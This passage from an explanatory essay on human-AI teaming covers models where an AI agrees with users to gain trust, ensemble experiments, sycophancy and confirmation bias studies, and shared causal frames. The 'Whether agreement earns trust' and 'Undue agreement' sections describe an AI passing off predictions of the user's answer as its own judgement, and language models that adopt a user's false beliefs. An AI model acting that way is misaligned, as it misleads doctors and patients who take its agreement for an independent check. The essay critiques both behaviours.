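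This exposes a problem with the survey's assumption of equal accuracy. An AI that copied the doctor in the running example would leave the team's accuracy at her 70% (90% when she is sure and 50% when she is guessing). Another AI might be right 70% of the time in both kinds of case. If she followed it only when guessing, the team would reach 80%. Someone choosing between two equally accurate systems would need to know which cases each gets wrong.

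But even an AI that reasons exactly like the doctor is not redundant if it has information she lacks, such as a test result from 2019 that she hasn't seen. It can also help if it reasons as she would when rested. If 10 of her 30 errors in every 100 patients are slips made when she is tired, such an AI could correct those 10, but not the 20 that come from her method. Reasoning differently is not valuable in itself, since an AI that answered at random would reason very differently from her and be useless.

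### Agreeing with people to win their trust

An AI that differs from its user may also lose her trust. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, build this into a model of how people use advice. When a person's confidence is above some threshold, she keeps her own answer. Below it, she follows the AI with probability $r$, which equals the share of her confident cases in which the AI agrees with her. If she is right with probability $H$ when unsure, and the AI with probability $A$ in the same cases, then

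$$\text{accuracy when unsure} = H + r\,(A-H)$$

An AI helps only if the human trusts it and it does better than she does where she is unsure, because the benefit is the product of these two factors. The table applies the model to the doctor in the running example.

| AI | Agrees with her when she is sure | Right when she is unsure | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time in all cases | 74% | 80% | 81.1% |
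| Always right when she is sure | 90% | 80% | 83.5% |
| Repeats her answer when she is sure | 100% | 80% | 85% |
| Repeats her answer in all cases | 100% | 50% | 70% |

If a person ignores advice when she is sure, an AI that repeats her mistakes in those cases can be a better partner than one that is always right in them. Correcting her then doesn't change her decision, and it can make her less willing to listen when she is unsure.

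A designer would therefore like an AI that agrees with the human in the first kind of case and outperforms her in the second. Amin, Yin and Khanna argue that a single AI can't do both as well as possible. In their simulation of college admissions, test scores are the better guide to who should get in for the group the committee is confident about, and grades are the better guide for the other group. A model given only scores and grades has to apply one rule to everyone, so fitting it more closely to one group makes it worse for the other.

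The exchange also gets steeper. Suppose a designer can set a model anywhere between $x=0$, where it agrees with the human as much as possible, and $x=1$, where it complements her as well as possible. Let the loss from disagreement be $x^2$ and the loss from errors when she is unsure be $(1-x)^2$. Reducing the first loss by one unit then increases the second by

$$\frac{1-x}{x}$$

The cost is 1 unit at $x=0.5$, 9 at $x=0.1$ and 99 at $x=0.01$. Near full agreement, little improvement is left, so the model has to change a lot for each further gain. Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that the cost grows without limit in this way for logistic regression and similar models if the two aims still conflict near the point of best agreement.

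This is a limit of simple models, though, more than a conflict between the two aims. The confident and unconfident cases don't overlap, so a model flexible enough to distinguish them could agree with the human in the confident cases and complement the human in the others. In the admissions simulation, the proposed alternative was given each applicant's group, information the single model didn't have.

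### Switching between two models

That alternative is an ensemble, which here means a system made of two models. One learns to predict the human's answers in cases where she is confident, and the other learns to predict the truth in cases where she isn't. Ideally, the system would show the first model's advice when she is confident and the second's when she isn't. But it usually can't observe her confidence, so it shows the advice of whichever model is more confident.

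Amin, Yin and Khanna prove that this shortcut is nearly as good as knowing her confidence, under conditions that assume much of the result. The agreeing model must be the more confident one whenever she is confident. If it is also the more confident one in a case where she is unsure, it must be almost as likely to be right as the other model. They also derive a minimum gain over the best single model:

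$$\text{gain} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(2\alpha-1)\,\mu\,p(1-p)\,D^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is her accuracy when confident, $p$ is the share of cases in which she is confident, $D$ is the distance between the two models' parameters, and $\mu$ measures how quickly performance worsens away from each model's best setting. The guaranteed gain is therefore largest when both kinds of case are common and call for very different models. But the formula counts disagreement with her as a loss even when she is wrong, so it doesn't directly measure the team's accuracy.

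The ensemble was tested on images of everyday objects, which people usually recognise, and dog breeds, which they often confuse. The human answers were simulated from a pilot study with 4,644 annotations of 500 images, and the model of trust determined when the simulated humans followed the AI. Without the AI, the simulated humans were right 65.1% of the time.

| AI | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
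| Standard | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to complement | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single AI trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The ensemble produced the most accurate team, six points better than the standard AI. But the team was 7.5 points less accurate than the ensemble alone, so it achieved augmentation but not complementarity, which requires the team to outperform both partners. The teams with the complementing AI and the single AI trained for the team did achieve complementarity. The researchers stopped training each network once it reached about human accuracy, to leave room for the human to contribute. A single network with more training might have matched the ensemble, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of switching.

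### Whether agreement earns trust

No people took part in these tests, so they can't show that agreement earns trust in the way the model assumes. The assumption has some support from experiments, cited by Amin, Yin and Khanna, in which people relied on an AI more if it had agreed with them when they were confident. But one of the main studies they cite, by Lu and Yin, concerns people who get little feedback about the AI's performance. A doctor who learns the outcomes can judge an AI by its record. If it were always right when she was sure, it would contradict her in 10% of those cases, and each time she would find out that she had been wrong. Those disagreements should raise her trust, but in the model they lower it.

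The model also assumes that confident people never change their minds, but in the experiment with art, sarcasm, cities and census records, participants moved further towards more confident advice however confident they had been. If the doctor in the comparison above accepted more than 30% of the corrections from the AI that is always right when she is sure, that team would overtake the one whose AI repeats her mistakes.

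Agreement can also lead people to trust an AI more than they should. An AI that agrees with someone on easy images, such as a parachute, may still be bad at hard ones, such as terriers. In the image experiment, the AI trained to agree was so poor at the hard cases that the simulated humans did worse following it than deciding alone.

This also makes the method's honesty questionable. When the ensemble shows the agreeing model's answer, the doctor will take it as the system's opinion about the patient, but it is a prediction of what she will say. The complementing model may have found signs that she is wrong. If she understood that the system was predicting her answer, she would have no reason to trust it more for agreeing with her, so the method works only while she misunderstands it. Even if she would have ignored a warning, the patient or a second doctor might have heeded it, and they may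 read the AI's agreement in the record as an independent check.

A designer could avoid the deception by labelling the agreeing model's output as a prediction of her answer, or by showing nothing when she is sure. The designer could also honestly show her how often the AI has been right in cases like those she finds hard, and that record should determine how much she trusts it.

### Undue agreement and confirmation bias

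Language models may agree with users too much without anyone intending it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) attributes it to training methods that reward agreement and user satisfaction. A sycophantic model can adopt a user's belief even when the evidence is against it.

Suppose the doctor tells the AI her answer when she is guessing, and the AI switches to her answer half of the time when it would otherwise have disagreed. The AI's accuracy in all the cases where she guesses falls from 80% to 65%. When the two agree, they are now right only 60% of the time, down from 80%. When they still disagree, the AI is right as often as before. A hospital can prevent this switching by recording the doctor's first answer without showing it to the AI.

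People's own biases can have a similar effect. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes, including a belief that the AI is usually right. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could consult a language model, which they knew was right most of the time. When the researchers asked the model directly, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

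People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. On average, the odds they gave to the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. So they had some ability to tell when the model was right, but they also became more confident in its wrong answers.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them follow its preferred answer less, and they were right more often when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the arguments had improved it. The probabilities they gave were less accurate than the others'. In a second study, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

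These results complicate the case for having the AI reason like the human. A doctor may understand an argument better because it resembles her own, but she may also be less inclined to question it.

### A shared frame without shared conclusions

Much of the disagreement between the two positions disappears if the AI shares the person's concepts, goals and assumptions about what causes what, but can reach different conclusions. Suppose a doctor and an AI both accept that either pneumonia or an old scar can cause a shadow on an X-ray. The doctor thinks this shadow is pneumonia, and the AI classifies it as a scar. They can settle the question by checking whether the shadow appears on last year's X-ray. If the AI could offer only a score based on textures she doesn't recognise, she would have to accept or reject it as a whole.

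Jain and Khurana propose developing AI for this kind of work, which they call collaborative causal sensemaking. The person and the AI build, criticise and revise a model of causes and goals together. In their example, a teacher has a physics student who misapplies Newton's third law. An ordinary assistant would prescribe a worksheet, whereas theirs points out that the student's diagrams are correct and asks whether the wording might be the problem. The teacher and the AI then test that idea.

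They sketch what such an assistant would maximise:

$$\text{task reward} - \lambda_W\, d_W - \lambda_G\, d_G$$

Here $d_W$ is the difference between the person's and the AI's beliefs about the world, $d_G$ is the difference between their goals, and the two $\lambda$s set how much each difference counts. Taken literally, the formula would reward an AI for adopting a teacher's mistaken belief, or for talking her out of a correct one. Jain and Khurana recognise both dangers, so they want the AI to keep its own hypotheses and to contest the teacher's when the evidence is strongly against them. They also suggest rewarding disagreements that lead to useful tests. No experiments have tested the proposal. Because nobody can observe a person's beliefs directly, designers would have to rely on substitutes, such as comparing causal diagrams drawn by each partner or testing whether each can predict the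 other's answers to "what if" questions.

A doctor and an AI that share a frame can also miss the same possibilities. If a drug reaction caused the shadow and their frame doesn't include that cause, they can agree on every step and still be wrong. The AI therefore has to be able to suggest a cause that the doctor hasn't considered.

When the human and the AI disagree, they need to know what kind of disagreement it is. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds, each with its own remedy. The medical examples here are not from the paper.

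| Disagreement about | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | How much worse a missed case is than a false alarm | Reconsider the priorities |
| Beliefs | Whether the shadow is a scar | Look for evidence that would distinguish the two |
| Procedure | Whether one X-ray is enough to start treatment | Agree on a rule |

In the proposed system, each premise behind a decision also has a status: draft, contested, committed or rejected. The system blocks any decision that depends on an uncommitted premise, unless the expert overrides the block and agrees to have the risk recorded. The AI raises a challenge only if the answer could change the decision and is worth the interruption.

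An example from Jain, Khurana and colleagues shows that classifying a disagreement can be difficult. A teacher plans to move a student on once the student gets 80% of routine exercises right. He reaches 85% but can't explain the idea or apply it to swimming. The researchers class this as a disagreement about procedure, because the test didn't measure the understanding that the teacher wanted. But if an exam were approaching, she might care more about the score, and the disagreement would be about goals. The system takes the type of disagreement from the label on the disputed premise, so someone must have labelled the premise correctly. The researchers predict faster decisions and better-judged reliance on the AI, which future experiments could test.

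### How the fit changes with experience

Even a good initial fit changes as people use the AI. Bei Yan, who studies teamwork between people and machines, calls the result "hybrid cognitive alignment". Neuroscience News' *Alignment is the Secret to Human-AI Teamwork* describes this as the gradual development of shared expectations about what the AI is for, how to use it and when human judgement should take precedence. People form these expectations by watching how the AI behaves, so a company can't install them with the software.

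A fixed division of tasks works only while the tasks stay the same. Yan's example, reported by her university, Stevens Institute of Technology, is trading algorithms, which can misread the market after a sudden fall or a major policy change. People then need to take over decisions that they had been right to leave to the software.

In Lu and Yan's theory, the process of alignment also depends on whether the AI resembles a tool, an assistant, a rigid teammate or a full teammate. With a full teammate, the human and the AI adjust to each other. The theory describes how coordination develops, but it doesn't establish how long the process takes or how often it ends in misplaced trust.

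People have good reasons to do some of the adapting. An AI that reasoned like each doctor in a hospital would need data about every one of them, and might give two doctors different advice about the same patient. It is often easier for all the doctors to learn where one AI is weak. But an update can suddenly make what they have learned wrong, as the example of the updated AI showed.

People may also change their minds about how they want to decide. Keswani and colleagues describe a hiring manager who says she values varied educational backgrounds but strongly favours graduates of elite universities. An AI that copied her choices would reproduce a habit she might reject, and one that followed her stated rule might surprise her. They suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether she wants to change her choices or her stated rule, so that the AI helps her form the reasoning it is meant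 to match.

When people adapt to an AI, the change can also affect how they work with each other. In the study of remotely piloted aircraft, the human teammates came to behave like the program, and the whole team's coordination suffered. People who predicted incomes with an AI kept some of its confidence when they went back to working alone. If an AI's habits spread through a hospital department in the same way, a second opinion from a colleague would become less independent, even when neither doctor had consulted the AI about the patient.
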